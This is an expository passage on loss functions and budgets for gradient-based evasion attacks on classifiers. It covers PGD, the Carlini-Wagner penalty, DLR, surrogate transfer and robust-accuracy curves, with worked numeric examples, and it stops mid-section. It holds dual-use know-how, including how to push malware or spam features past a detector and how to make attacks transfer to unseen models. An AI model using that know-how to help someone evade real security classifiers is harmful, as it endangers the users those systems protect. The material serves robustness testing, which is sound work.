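# Objective functions for gradient-based evasion attacks on classifiers

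## How a gradient-based evasion attack works

An evasion attack changes an input at test time so that a trained classifier, such as a spam filter or an image classifier, mislabels it. The attacker alters only the input, not the classifier's training. An altered input that gets the wrong label is called an adversarial example. Gradient-based attacks use calculus to compute how the classifier's scores respond to a small change in each part of the input, move the input slightly in the direction that most shifts the scores toward a wrong label, and repeat. Developers run the same attacks on their own classifiers to learn how much tampering they can withstand.

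*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces evasion attacks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon by Lowd and Meek, fooled linear spam filters by changing a few well-chosen words in an email. These attacks suited only linear classifiers, and some researchers then hoped that nonlinear ones would be harder to evade. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) showed that following the gradient could evade small neural networks and support vector machines with nonlinear kernels, which score an input by its similarity to stored training samples.

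Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same phenomenon while investigating what deep image networks had learned. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. The changes they found were almost imperceptible, although, according to Biggio and Roli, they had expected the object or its background to change visibly.

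### Scores, labels and the decision boundary

A two-class classifier applies a discriminant function g to the input x and compares the result, g(x), with a threshold. In the malware setting of Biggio and colleagues, x is a list of measured features of a file. The classifier labels the file malicious when g(x) is zero or more and legitimate when it is negative. The inputs where g(x) equals zero form the decision boundary.

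A gradient-based evasion attack uses the classifier's score g(x), which changes continuously with the input. The label gives an attacker little guidance because it stays the same under almost every small change. The gradient ∇g(x) lists how fast g rises as each feature increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers g fastest. For a linear classifier, g(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is the weight vector w everywhere, so the weights alone determine which features to change. For a nonlinear classifier, the gradient varies with x, so the attack has to recompute it after every step.

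With more than two classes there is a score for each class. These raw scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The largest logit always gets the largest probability, so the logits and the probabilities give the same label. The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, and it serves the same purpose for many classes as g does for two. If the first class in the example is the true one, the margin is 2. The margin is zero at the decision boundary and negative when the classifier is wrong.

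### The attacker's problem

Written out, the attack solves

minimise L(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′ ≤ 1

where x is the original input, x′ the altered one, and L a loss that falls as the classifier gets closer to the desired mistake. The loss, the constraints and any added terms together make up the objective. With two classes L can simply be g. With many classes the logit margin is one candidate among several, and the candidates behave quite differently in practice. Many papers write the problem the other way up, with a loss that the attack maximises (often the very loss that training minimised), which changes only the sign. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack wants one particular class.

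The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attack may make. The second constraint keeps the input valid, since no pixel can be darker than black. Testers can tighten that constraint by fixing the background pixels at their original values, as Biggio and Roli describe. This keeps the change on the object, which is useful for attacks on physical objects.

A budget limits the distance between the original input and the altered one. The l1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all features. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l∞ (l-infinity) distance is the largest change to any one feature, regardless of how many others change. If an attack changes only two pixels, one by 0.3 and the other by 0.4, the l1 distance is 0.7, the l2 distance is 0.5 and the l∞ distance is 0.4.

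On images, an l1 budget tends to produce a few heavily altered pixels, resembling salt-and-pepper noise, whereas l2 and l∞ budgets spread faint changes over the whole image. Biggio and colleagues used l1 when they altered a handwritten 3 until a classifier labelled it a 7. They allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels over 784 pixels, an average of about six levels per pixel on a scale of 255, but the attack could distribute the change unevenly. A common l∞ budget on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, is 8/255, which allows every pixel value to change by up to eight levels.

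These distances stand in for what matters in an application, such as whether the picture still looks the same to a person or the spam still carries its message. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, concede that no such distance matches human perception perfectly, but they used the standard ones partly because the defence they were testing was claimed to be robust under them.

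### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to attack within a fixed budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as a general test of neural networks, and the 2013 algorithm of Biggio and colleagues has the same skeleton. With an l∞ budget, one update is

x′ ← Π( x′ − α · sign(∇L(x′)) )

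where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any stray point to the permitted region.

The search starts at the original input or at a random point within the budget. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) also lists a sample from the target class as a starting point. The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeping the classifier's parameters fixed, and then takes a step. Under an l∞ budget, the step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every feature with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount α. Under an l2 budget, the step follows the gradient, rescaled to a set length.

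The attack then applies projection. For l∞, it trims every individual change larger than ε back to ε, and for l2, it shrinks the whole change to length ε if it is longer. The attack also clips any value outside the valid range.

For example, suppose a classifier has two features and g(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.55, and a malicious input is at (0.60, 0.40). The l∞ budget is 0.10 and the step size is 0.08. The gradient is (2, −1) everywhere, so the attack lowers x₁ and raises x₂.

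| Point | x₁ | x₂ | g(x) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 | malicious |
| After the first step | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.01 | malicious |
| After the second step, before projection | 0.44 | 0.56 | −0.23 | outside the budget |
| After projection | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.05 | legitimate |

After the second step, each feature has moved by 0.16, so projection reduces the change to 0.10. The point is still just across the boundary. The attack would have failed under an l2 budget of 0.10, where the lowest reachable score is about 0.03, or an l1 budget of 0.10, where it is 0.05. Whether the attack succeeds depends on how distance is measured as well as the size of the budget, so a budget is not useful unless its distance is stated.

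Biggio and colleagues ended the search when the objective had almost stopped falling. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD for a fixed number of steps, for instance 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.3. An attack should return the best point on its path, because the loss does not always fall from one step to the next, and the classifier may get the last point right even though it got an earlier one wrong. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in four widely used Python libraries mistakenly returned the last point, which discarded successes the attack had already found.

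A descent can also end at a poor solution, so testers restart it from several random points and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

That has held up fairly well on their own networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested models from that work with a stronger set of attacks. Accuracy under attack fell from the reported 47.0% to 44.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 89.6% to 88.5% on MNIST. But plain PGD with a fixed step size and the usual training loss sometimes failed badly on other people's networks.

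### Full knowledge and surrogate models

Computing the gradient requires access to the model. An attacker who has the model has full knowledge, which makes the attack white-box. Biggio and Roli treat this as the worst case that a security test should cover. An attacker without access can train a surrogate model on similar data, attack the surrogate, and hope that the result transfers to the target.

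Adversarial examples built against a surrogate model often fool the target too. Biggio and colleagues tested this on detectors of malicious PDF files, each trained on 500 files. They trained surrogates on only 100 files, labelled by querying the target, and the evasion rate was only slightly lower than with full knowledge of the target. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between digit classifiers of different shapes. Adversarial examples built against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units also fooled a network with 100-unit layers 20.3% of the time. Random noise about one and a half times as large as those adversarial changes never fooled the smaller network, and noise more than four times as large fooled it 5% of the time. Adversarial examples built against the smaller network fooled the larger one only 6.6% of the time, so the success of a transfer depends a good deal on the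 pair of models.

Testers sometimes use surrogates too, when the target contains a component that has no usable gradient. But accuracy under a transferred attack overstates the target's robustness. On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017, accuracy was 50.0% after seven PGD steps computed on the network itself, and 64.2% when the same attack was computed on an independently trained copy.

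### Robust accuracy and the security evaluation curve

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still classifies correctly when the tester attacks each one within the budget. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) defines it as one minus the attack's success rate. An input that the classifier already gets wrong counts as a successful attack that needed no change.

Robust accuracy at a single budget can mislead, so it helps to plot a security evaluation curve, which shows robust accuracy at each budget. The curve starts at ordinary accuracy on untouched inputs, where the budget is zero, and falls as the budget grows. Biggio and Roli illustrate its use with two hypothetical classifiers. One is more accurate on clean data but loses accuracy faster under attack, so choosing by clean accuracy alone would lead to the wrong choice. An attack that records the smallest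 successful change for each input provides the whole curve at once, since robust accuracy at any budget is the share of inputs whose recorded change is larger than that budget.

In security work, the curve often shows the miss rate instead of accuracy. Biggio and colleagues held the false-alarm rate of their PDF detectors at 0.5% and plotted the share of malicious files that got through. The linear support vector machine missed nearly all malicious files once the budget allowed 5 to 10 changes to the feature counts.

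The right-hand side of the curve is a useful check on the attack. If every pixel may move by more than half its range, an attack can turn any picture into the same flat grey, which contains no information about the original. Yet Mądry and colleagues point out that an earlier paper reported 70% accuracy against a one-step attack with an l∞ budget of 0.7. Accuracy that high must be due to the weakness of the attack.

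The same problem is harder to spot at ordinary perturbation budgets. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but an attack can fail simply because its search was too weak to find one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and Carlini and Wagner warn that a weak attack makes the bound useless. At a fixed budget of 0.3, the same MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues scored 95.6% against a single gradient step, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 random restarts.

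Occasionally, a proof gives a lower bound on a classifier's robust accuracy. Croce and Hein measured 93.96% for an MNIST network that had been reported at 96.38% and had a proven lower bound of 93.32%, so its true robust accuracy is between 93.32% and 93.96%. Most classifiers have no such guarantee, so readers can judge a robustness claim only by the attack used to test it. Of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein retested in 2020, all but one were less robust than their papers had reported. Thirteen lost more than ten percentage points, and eight lost more than thirty. One digit classifier dropped from a reported robust accuracy of 64.25% to zero.

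## Choosing how far to go: just past the boundary or deep into another class

An attack that has just crossed the decision boundary can stop there or use the rest of its budget to push the input further into the wrong class. The input is misclassified either way, but the extra distance matters when the classifier that receives it differs slightly from the one attacked, either because a developer has adjusted it or because the attacker used a surrogate.

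### Three formulations

A minimum-distance attack seeks the nearest mistake:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to label(x′) ≠ y and 0 ≤ x′ ≤ 1

where y is the true label. A targeted version requires label(x′) = t for a chosen class t. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem this way in 2013. The attack measures how far each input lies from the decision boundary. Because a search can miss the nearest mistake, the distance it returns is an upper bound on the true one. The constraint is also awkward for gradient descent, as Cinà and colleagues point out, because the label jumps from one class to another and so provides no gradient to follow.

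A maximum-confidence attack looks for the most confident mistake within a given budget. It solves the fixed-budget problem set out earlier, using the logit margin as the loss, or g when there are only two classes. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, extended the two-class attack of Biggio and colleagues to many classes. Their untargeted version lowers the true class's score relative to the highest-scoring other class. Their targeted version raises the chosen class's score above all the others, even when another wrong class is nearer. Running the attack over a test set measures the classifier's accuracy at the stated budget, and the final margins show how confident the mistakes are.

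Carlini and Wagner start from the minimum-distance problem and replace the label constraint with a penalty. For the l2 distance, their attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(z_other − z_t, −κ)

where z_t is the logit of the target class and z_other is the highest logit among the remaining classes. The penalty falls as the target class gains on its rivals, and it stops falling once the target leads by κ (kappa). Beyond that point only the distance term changes, so going deeper brings no benefit.

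The attack settles at the boundary when κ is zero, while a κ of 5 requires the target logit to exceed every other logit by 5. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a lead of κ makes the target class e^κ times as probable as the runner-up, which is about 150 times for a κ of 5 and 485 million times for a κ of 20. The attack therefore measures the smallest change that produces a mistake of a given confidence.

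The same κ can be a large or small lead depending on the network, because some networks produce much larger logits than others. Carlini and Wagner measured an average logit size of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one trained with defensive distillation, so a lead of 20 that is large on the first network is small on the second.

The constant c sets the weight of the penalty relative to the distance. In the 2016 tests on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary, because the early steps reduced the penalty and did little to limit the distance. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that works for each input.

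| Formulation | Fixed in advance | Optimised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | a wrong label | distance | distance to the boundary |
| Maximum confidence | budget | margin | accuracy at that budget |
| Penalty form with κ | margin | distance | distance to a mistake of that confidence |

### A small shift of the threshold

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues gave the basic argument for going deep into the legitimate class. A point whose score is barely on the legitimate side evades the classifier, but the defender can undo such an attack by moving the decision threshold slightly. A sensible attacker would therefore make the score as low as the budget allows.

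Suppose a classifier computes g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and flags an input as malicious when g is at least 0. The features can take any value, and the attack starts from (2, 1), where g = 10. The weight vector (3, 4) has length 5, so g falls by 5 for each unit of l2 distance in the direction of steepest descent. The boundary is therefore 10/5 = 2 units away. An attack that can move up to 3 units can go one unit past the boundary and reach g = −5.

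| Point | Position | Distance moved | g | Threshold at 0 | Threshold at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | 0 | 10 | caught | caught |
| Just past the boundary | about (0.8, −0.6) | just over 2 | just below 0 | evades | caught |
| Deep | (0.2, −1.4) | 3 | −5 | evades | evades |

If the defender moves the threshold to −1, the classifier catches the boundary point but still misses the deep one. To catch the deep point, the defender would have to lower the threshold to −5, and every legitimate input that scores between −5 and 0 would then set off a false alarm.

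The penalty form reaches the same deep point when κ is 5. With two classes the penalty is max(g, −κ). Until g reaches −κ, the objective after moving a distance r along the steepest route is r² + c(10 − 5r), which is smallest at r = 2.5c. With c at 0.4 the attack would stop after one unit, where g is still 5, and fail. It needs a c of at least 0.8 to reach the boundary and at least 1.2 to reach g = −5, so it has to search over c.

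Rounding can also make a point just past the boundary fail, even without a defender. Image files store whole-number grey levels, but the attack works with continuous values, so its result has to be rounded. This rarely affected earlier attacks, which made larger changes, but Carlini and Wagner found that their changes were small enough for rounding to matter. When rounding spoiled an example, they repaired it by adjusting one pixel at a time.

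The threshold argument applies only to points made before the classifier changed. An attacker who knows the new threshold can run the attack again, and in the example the new boundary is only 2.2 units away. Depth also doesn't affect robust accuracy on a fixed classifier if the search is perfect. Some point within the budget has a negative margin exactly when the nearest mistake lies within the budget, so both kinds of attack would succeed on the same inputs.

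Biggio and Roli argue that a security test should assume an attacker who uses the whole perturbation budget to cause the most confident mistake. They call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed, and trace the idea to early work on deep networks, which studied how sensitive the networks were to small changes. Assuming such an attacker is reasonable when the attacker cannot be sure which version of the classifier will receive the input, but it is less necessary when a developer is testing the exact model that will be deployed.

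### Depth and transfer to other models

Replacing the classifier can change the score by far more than a shift of the threshold. To measure transfer, *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) considers only inputs that both models classify correctly and whose altered versions fool the surrogate. The transfer rate is the share of these altered inputs that also fool the target. For a targeted attack to count as transferring, both models must assign the chosen class. Without the restrictions on inputs, the rate would also reflect how accurate the two models are and how strong the attack is on the surrogate.

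In 2016, Carlini and Wagner measured how confidence affects transfer between two MNIST networks, each trained on a different half of the training data. They attacked one network with κ values from 0 to 40 and then tested the altered digits on the other. The transfer rate rose linearly until κ reached about 20, then levelled off at nearly 100%.

They then repeated the test with a distilled network as the target. Defensive distillation trains a network on the softened probabilities produced by an earlier network of the same size, and it had appeared to cut the success of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. High-confidence examples from the undefended network still transferred to the distilled one, but the transfer rate reached 100% only at κ = 40, twice the value needed for the ordinary network.

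Carlini and Wagner had already broken the distilled network by attacking it directly, but the transfer test needs no gradients from the target, so it can expose a defence that mainly deprives attacks of a usable gradient, as distillation does. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a defence build high-confidence examples on an undefended model and show that these examples fail against the defended one.

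A defence can pass that test because the surrogate was a poor choice. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compares attackers who may use only undefended surrogates with attackers who may also use defended ones. Allowing defended surrogates increased the expected loss of accuracy by a factor of 3.73 (12.58 percentage points) on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 (4.22 points) on ImageNet. A transfer test should therefore include defended surrogates as well as the undefended model that Carlini and Wagner suggested.

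A higher κ also requires a larger change to the image, and larger changes tend to transfer better anyway. *BlackboxBench* (2023) found that transfer success rose with the perturbation budget for every transfer method it compared. Carlini and Wagner plotted the transfer rate against κ alone, so their curves don't separate the effect of confidence from the effect of the larger change.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived an approximate formula that connects the two. They took it from earlier work that more confident examples transfer better, and used maximum-confidence attacks throughout, so their experiments do not compare deep points with boundary points. Their formula treats the target's loss as a straight line near the original input. An attack that moves a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient then raises the target's loss by about

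ε · R · S

where S is the length of the target's gradient and R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. R equals 1 when the surrogate and the target are the same model, and it is near 0 when their gradients are unrelated.

In the earlier example, the surrogate is g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Suppose the real target computes 4x₁ + 3x₂ with a threshold of 0, so the original input (2, 1) scores 11 on the target. Here S is 5 and R is 0.96, so the target's score falls by 4.8 for each unit of distance. The surrogate's boundary point, 2 units away, still scores 1.4 on the target and is detected. The deep point scores −3.4 and evades detection, as would any point more than about 2.3 units away in the same direction. If R were zero, the target's score would stay at 11 at any distance.

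The choice of surrogate therefore matters as well as the depth of the attack. To study it, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, with 5,900 digits for the target and 5,900 different ones for the surrogate. They compared several learning methods, each in a simpler, strongly regularised version and a more complex one. Regularisation discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Attacks built on the simpler surrogates transferred better on average, most clearly at the middle l2 budget of 2, even when those surrogates were trained on only 20% of the surrogate data. Tests on Android malware, with budgets of up to 30 changed features, confirmed the main findings.

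Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the loss. A complex model's loss has many local dips, and their positions shift when the training data change. An attack can settle in a dip near the original input that the target model's loss does not have. Adversarial examples for the simpler models needed larger changes but were more likely to fool other models. By the same reasoning, a minimum-distance attack on a complex surrogate should be especially likely to find mistakes specific to that surrogate, though the experiments did not test this directly.

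An attack doesn't need to go deep into another class to evade some classifiers. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were vulnerable to small transferred changes in the digit experiment. One tree separated 8s from 9s by checking whether a single pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the tree's decision. The forests were much harder to evade in the malware experiment, where the attack could change only a few features and was unlikely to affect all the trees.

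Transfer varied widely in measurements from 2025 and 2026. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), untargeted PGD examples succeeded 75% of the time on AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, and 92% on a much larger network. The study did not vary confidence.

Strong effects on one model can also nearly vanish on another. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports attacks on models that answer questions about images, aimed at spoiling the models' confidence estimates rather than their answers. It scores how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Changes optimised on Gemma-3-12B lowered this score by 0.44 to 0.51 on Gemma and by an average of 0.006 to 0.024 on three other models. Changes optimised on LLaVA-OV-7B lowered it by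 0.71 to 0.76 on LLaVA and by about 0.02 on other models.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) gives a possible reason for such failures. Attacks that altered the input images worked nearly as well on other image classifiers as on the original one. Attacks that altered the values in a network's hidden layers succeeded on that network but largely failed on others. Two networks receive the same pixels, but they may arrange their internal values quite differently. R in the formula above can be close to zero even when the attack is very effective on its source network.

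Theory offers some limited support for aiming at a large margin. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) considers a targeted attack with an ideal target margin γ and uses a quantity D for how much a given model departs from the ideal. The attack is sure to transfer to that model if D is less than γ²/2. If D averages no more than κ̄ over the possible target models, Markov's inequality implies that the transfer rate is at least

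1 − 2κ̄/γ²

or zero if that number is negative. This κ̄ measures differences between models and is unrelated to Carlini and Wagner's κ. If κ̄ is 0.5, a margin of 1 guarantees nothing, a margin of 2 guarantees a transfer rate of 75%, and a margin of 4 guarantees about 94%. The guarantee never gets worse as the margin grows, but in practice nobody knows κ̄ for models they cannot inspect.

None of these newer studies varies the required margin while holding the size of the change fixed, so the κ curves from 2016 remain the most direct evidence of the studies discussed. Even a high transfer rate is little help in predicting whether a single input will transfer. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular example would fool an unseen model.

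### What depth costs in visible change

The extra distance needed to push an input deeper into another class depends on how steeply the classifier's scores change. Under the straight-line approximation, an extra margin of κ requires an extra distance of κ divided by the length of the margin's gradient. In the example with g, five more units of score took 5/5 = 1 more unit of distance, which raised the total change by half. On a classifier with gradients ten times as large, the same increase in score would take only 0.1.

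Demontis and colleagues found that fooling simpler classifiers took larger, more visible changes to the digits, while slight changes were enough to fool complex ones. They expect attacks on deep image networks to be imperceptible more often because those networks have many inputs and large gradients.

Melis and colleagues tested the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot that recognises household objects. In one example, the attack made the system label a bottle of laundry detergent as a cup, and the researchers then increased the budget well beyond the minimum needed for this. Biggio and Roli report that the changes became barely visible only above an l2 distance of about 150 to 200. Spread evenly over the three colour values of each pixel in a 128 × 128 image, a distance of 200 would change each value by about 0.9 grey levels out of 255. An attack on such images can therefore go well past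 the boundary before a person would notice.

With a large enough budget, the network's internal features for the detergent image also came to resemble those of real cups, although the picture did not look like a cup. Small, simple images leave less room for such changes, since a visible stroke on a handwritten digit may turn it into another digit for a human reader too.

Going deeper into another class has limits. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) discusses attacks that may redraw an image freely instead of staying within a small distance of the original. If such an attack adds strong visual evidence of the target class, independent classifiers will tend to agree on that class because the evidence is really in the image. The paper argues that an attack cannot achieve extremely high transfer while preserving the identity of the original subject. A transfer rate near 100% is therefore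 hard to interpret without the size of the change and some example images.

### The case for minimum-distance attacks

Maximum-confidence attacks need a budget, which is often chosen arbitrarily. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found that defence rankings can depend heavily on that choice. Their alternative uses minimum-distance attacks, which need no preset budget and return a distance for every sample. Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli co-authored the paper, so their earlier criticism of minimal perturbations evidently does not extend to every use of these attacks.

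Scionis and colleagues examined 30 defended classifiers, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. When they varied the budget, 17 of the CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the l2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet defences moved at least two places in the l∞ ranking. Swaps beyond the usual test budget were less common under l∞, where they found only one pair. Testing at a single budget can still be enough when an application sets a real limit on the attacker.

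Minimum-distance attacks used to be slow. When Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions, they tried 20 values of c for each input and ran 10,000 gradient steps per value, or 200,000 in total. They noted that 1,000 steps usually came close to the best result, but the repeated search still took a lot of computation.

Recent attacks adjust the distance during a single run. Scionis and colleagues adapted a version of PGD that estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the current score by the size of the gradient, which gives exactly 10/5 = 2 in the earlier example. The attack searches within that radius, shrinking it after finding a misclassified input and expanding it otherwise. The adjustments get smaller over the run. Each run takes 500 steps, with one forward and one backward pass through the model per step, or 1,000 passes in total.

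In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) improved another fast minimum-distance attack by tuning its loss, optimiser and step-size schedule. On 12 robust models, the tuned attack found smaller adversarial changes than competing attacks did. A poorly tuned minimum-distance search overstates robustness, just as a poorly tuned fixed-budget search does.

To reduce that risk, Scionis and colleagues combined several minimum-distance attacks and kept the smallest successful change for each input. On 13 defences they had not used to choose the combination, they compared it with AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020 and that testers run at a single chosen budget. Under l2, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 with 4,000 passes per input, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes at just one budget. With 12,000 passes, the combination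 matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 under l1 and on 10 under l∞.

The scores measure how close each method came to the best curve that the full pool of minimum-distance attacks could produce, with 100% meaning it matched that curve. On one ImageNet defence under l2, AutoAttack scored 93.67% and the new combination scored 98.42%. Under l∞, the gaps were mostly a fraction of a percentage point, and AutoAttack scored higher in some cases. The comparison slightly favours the new combination because its attacks come from the same pool that defines the best curve, while the researchers had to estimate AutoAttack's curve from separate tests at ten budgets.

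For a fixed classifier, a good minimum-distance attack gives more information about robustness than a test at one budget, with comparable computation. The points it finds still lie close to the boundary, so their distances do not show how well the same examples would still work if the threshold or model changed. A tester who needs both kinds of information can repeat the attack with several values of κ and record how much further each input must move to be misclassified with confidence.

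## Choosing the loss the attack optimises

An attack needs a loss to optimise in place of the predicted label, whether it stops at the decision boundary or goes deep into another class. Common losses usually improve as the classifier gets closer to a mistake, but they can lead the search in different directions, and some provide almost no gradient when the classifier is very confident.

### Four losses and their gradients

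Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. An untargeted attack changes the input to raise the same quantity:

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here z_y is the true class's logit and p_y is its probability.

The logit margin, with r for the true class's strongest rival, is:

m = z_y − z_r

The attack lowers m. Many papers call −m the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner.

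In 2020, Croce and Hein proposed the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR. It divides the margin by the gap between the highest logit z₁ and the third-highest z₃, counting the true class among them:

DLR = −(z_y − z_r) / (z₁ − z₃)

The attack raises DLR, which lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right.

The probability margin loss uses probabilities where the logit margin uses logits. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, proposed it for testing many images quickly:

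PM = p_r − p_y

The attack raises this one too. The gradient of each loss with respect to the input is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

- ∇CE = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes
- ∇m = ∇z_y − ∇z_r
- ∇DLR = [−(z_r − z₃)∇z_y + (z_y − z₃)∇z_r − (z_y − z_r)∇z₃] / (z_y − z₃)²
- ∇PM = (p_y − p_r) Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ + p_r∇z_r − p_y∇z_y, with the sum over all classes

The DLR line holds while the classifier is still right, so that z₁ and z_y are the same logit.

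Suppose a classifier has four classes with logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is the true one. The table gives each loss for these logits and for logits ten times as large. The last column shows how strongly the attack pushes each of the original logits up or down.

| Loss | Attack | Logits 5, 3, 1, 0 | Logits 50, 30, 10, 0 | Push on each logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | raises it | 0.149 | about 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −0.138, +0.117, +0.016, +0.006 |
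| Logit margin | lowers it | 2 | 20 | −1, +1, 0, 0 |
| DLR | raises it | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.125, +0.25, −0.125, 0 |
| Probability margin | raises it | −0.745 | almost −1 | −0.220, +0.204, +0.012, +0.004 |

All four losses lower the true class's score and raise its rival's. Cross-entropy also raises the scores of the other wrong classes, in proportion to their probabilities. Xie and colleagues think this helps the search explore several wrong classes but makes it harder to concentrate on one. The logit margin uses only the scores of the true class and its rival.

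Maximising DLR pushes the third-largest logit down, which can raise the loss without bringing the input any closer to misclassification. If the third logit falls from 1 to 0, for example, DLR can rise from −0.5 to −0.4 while the true class still leads by 2. Croce and Hein chose the denominator to favour points where the top two logits are close together and well above the third, which they argue biases the search towards changing the label.

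The probability margin mixes two older losses. Its gradient equals p_y times the gradient of cross-entropy plus p_r times the gradient of log p_r, which an attack targeting the rival class would follow. The probability margin therefore behaves much like cross-entropy while the classifier is confident in the true class. At the boundary, where p_y and p_r are equal, its gradient points in the same direction as that of the logit margin, which is the sum of the same two gradients with equal weights.

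### When the logits grow

Multiplying the weights and biases of a network's last layer by ten multiplies every logit by ten without changing any predicted label. The same adversarial examples still exist at the same distances, so a good test should give the same robust accuracy before and after.

With the larger logits, the cross-entropy gradient on the first two logits shrinks in magnitude from more than a tenth to about two billionths. A small gradient does not in itself harm an l∞ attack, but computer arithmetic can round one this small to zero. The gradient's direction also changes, because the second class's share of the upward push rises from 84% to practically all of it, while the third class's share falls from 11% to almost nothing.

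The probability margin, the newest of the four losses, has the same weakness on networks with very large logits because it also depends on the softmax function. Its gradient falls to about four billionths.

Multiplying the logits by ten makes the logit margin's gradient ten times longer without changing its direction. This makes no difference to PGD, but in Carlini and Wagner's penalty form, c and κ would need rescaling too.

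Scaling up the logits changes neither DLR nor its gradient with respect to the input, because the loss's numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. Croce and Hein designed DLR to depend only on things that can affect the label. However, it needs at least three classes, so it cannot test an ordinary two-class detector.

### A higher loss without a mistake

Cross-entropy can also lead the attack to the wrong point when the logits are small and the arithmetic is exact. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this with a linear classifier that has two features and three classes, with logits −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), the true class is the first, and the l2 budget is 0.8.

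| Point | Logits | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0, −1) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.55 | 1 | correct |
| Highest cross-entropy (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | 0.2 | correct |
| Lowest margin (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | −0.13 | wrong |

An attack that finds the maximum cross-entropy within the budget ends at the second point and fails, while a margin-based attack finds the third point and succeeds. Cross-entropy sums the exponentiated scores of all the wrong classes, so two wrong classes with scores fairly close below the true class's can raise the loss more than one with a score above it.

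The third point also has lower cross-entropy than the second, although only the third is an error. In general, an error has cross-entropy of at least log 2, or about 0.69, because the true class cannot have more than half the probability. With ten classes, a correct answer can have cross-entropy of almost log 10, or about 2.30. A cross-entropy between those two values can come from either a correct answer or an error.

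The margin losses don't have this ambiguity. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) proves that −m and DLR are negative for every correct answer and zero or higher for every error, counting ties as errors. The same is true of the probability margin.

An attack that keeps the best point on its path should select that point by its predicted label, because the point with the highest cross-entropy may still be classified correctly.

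The three-class example is artificial and does not show how often the problem occurs in real networks. The comparisons on defended classifiers below are better evidence of that.

### Any wrong class or a chosen one

The untargeted and targeted attacks of Melis and colleagues share a single formula:

Ω(x) = f_k(x) − max f_l(x), with the maximum over all classes l other than k

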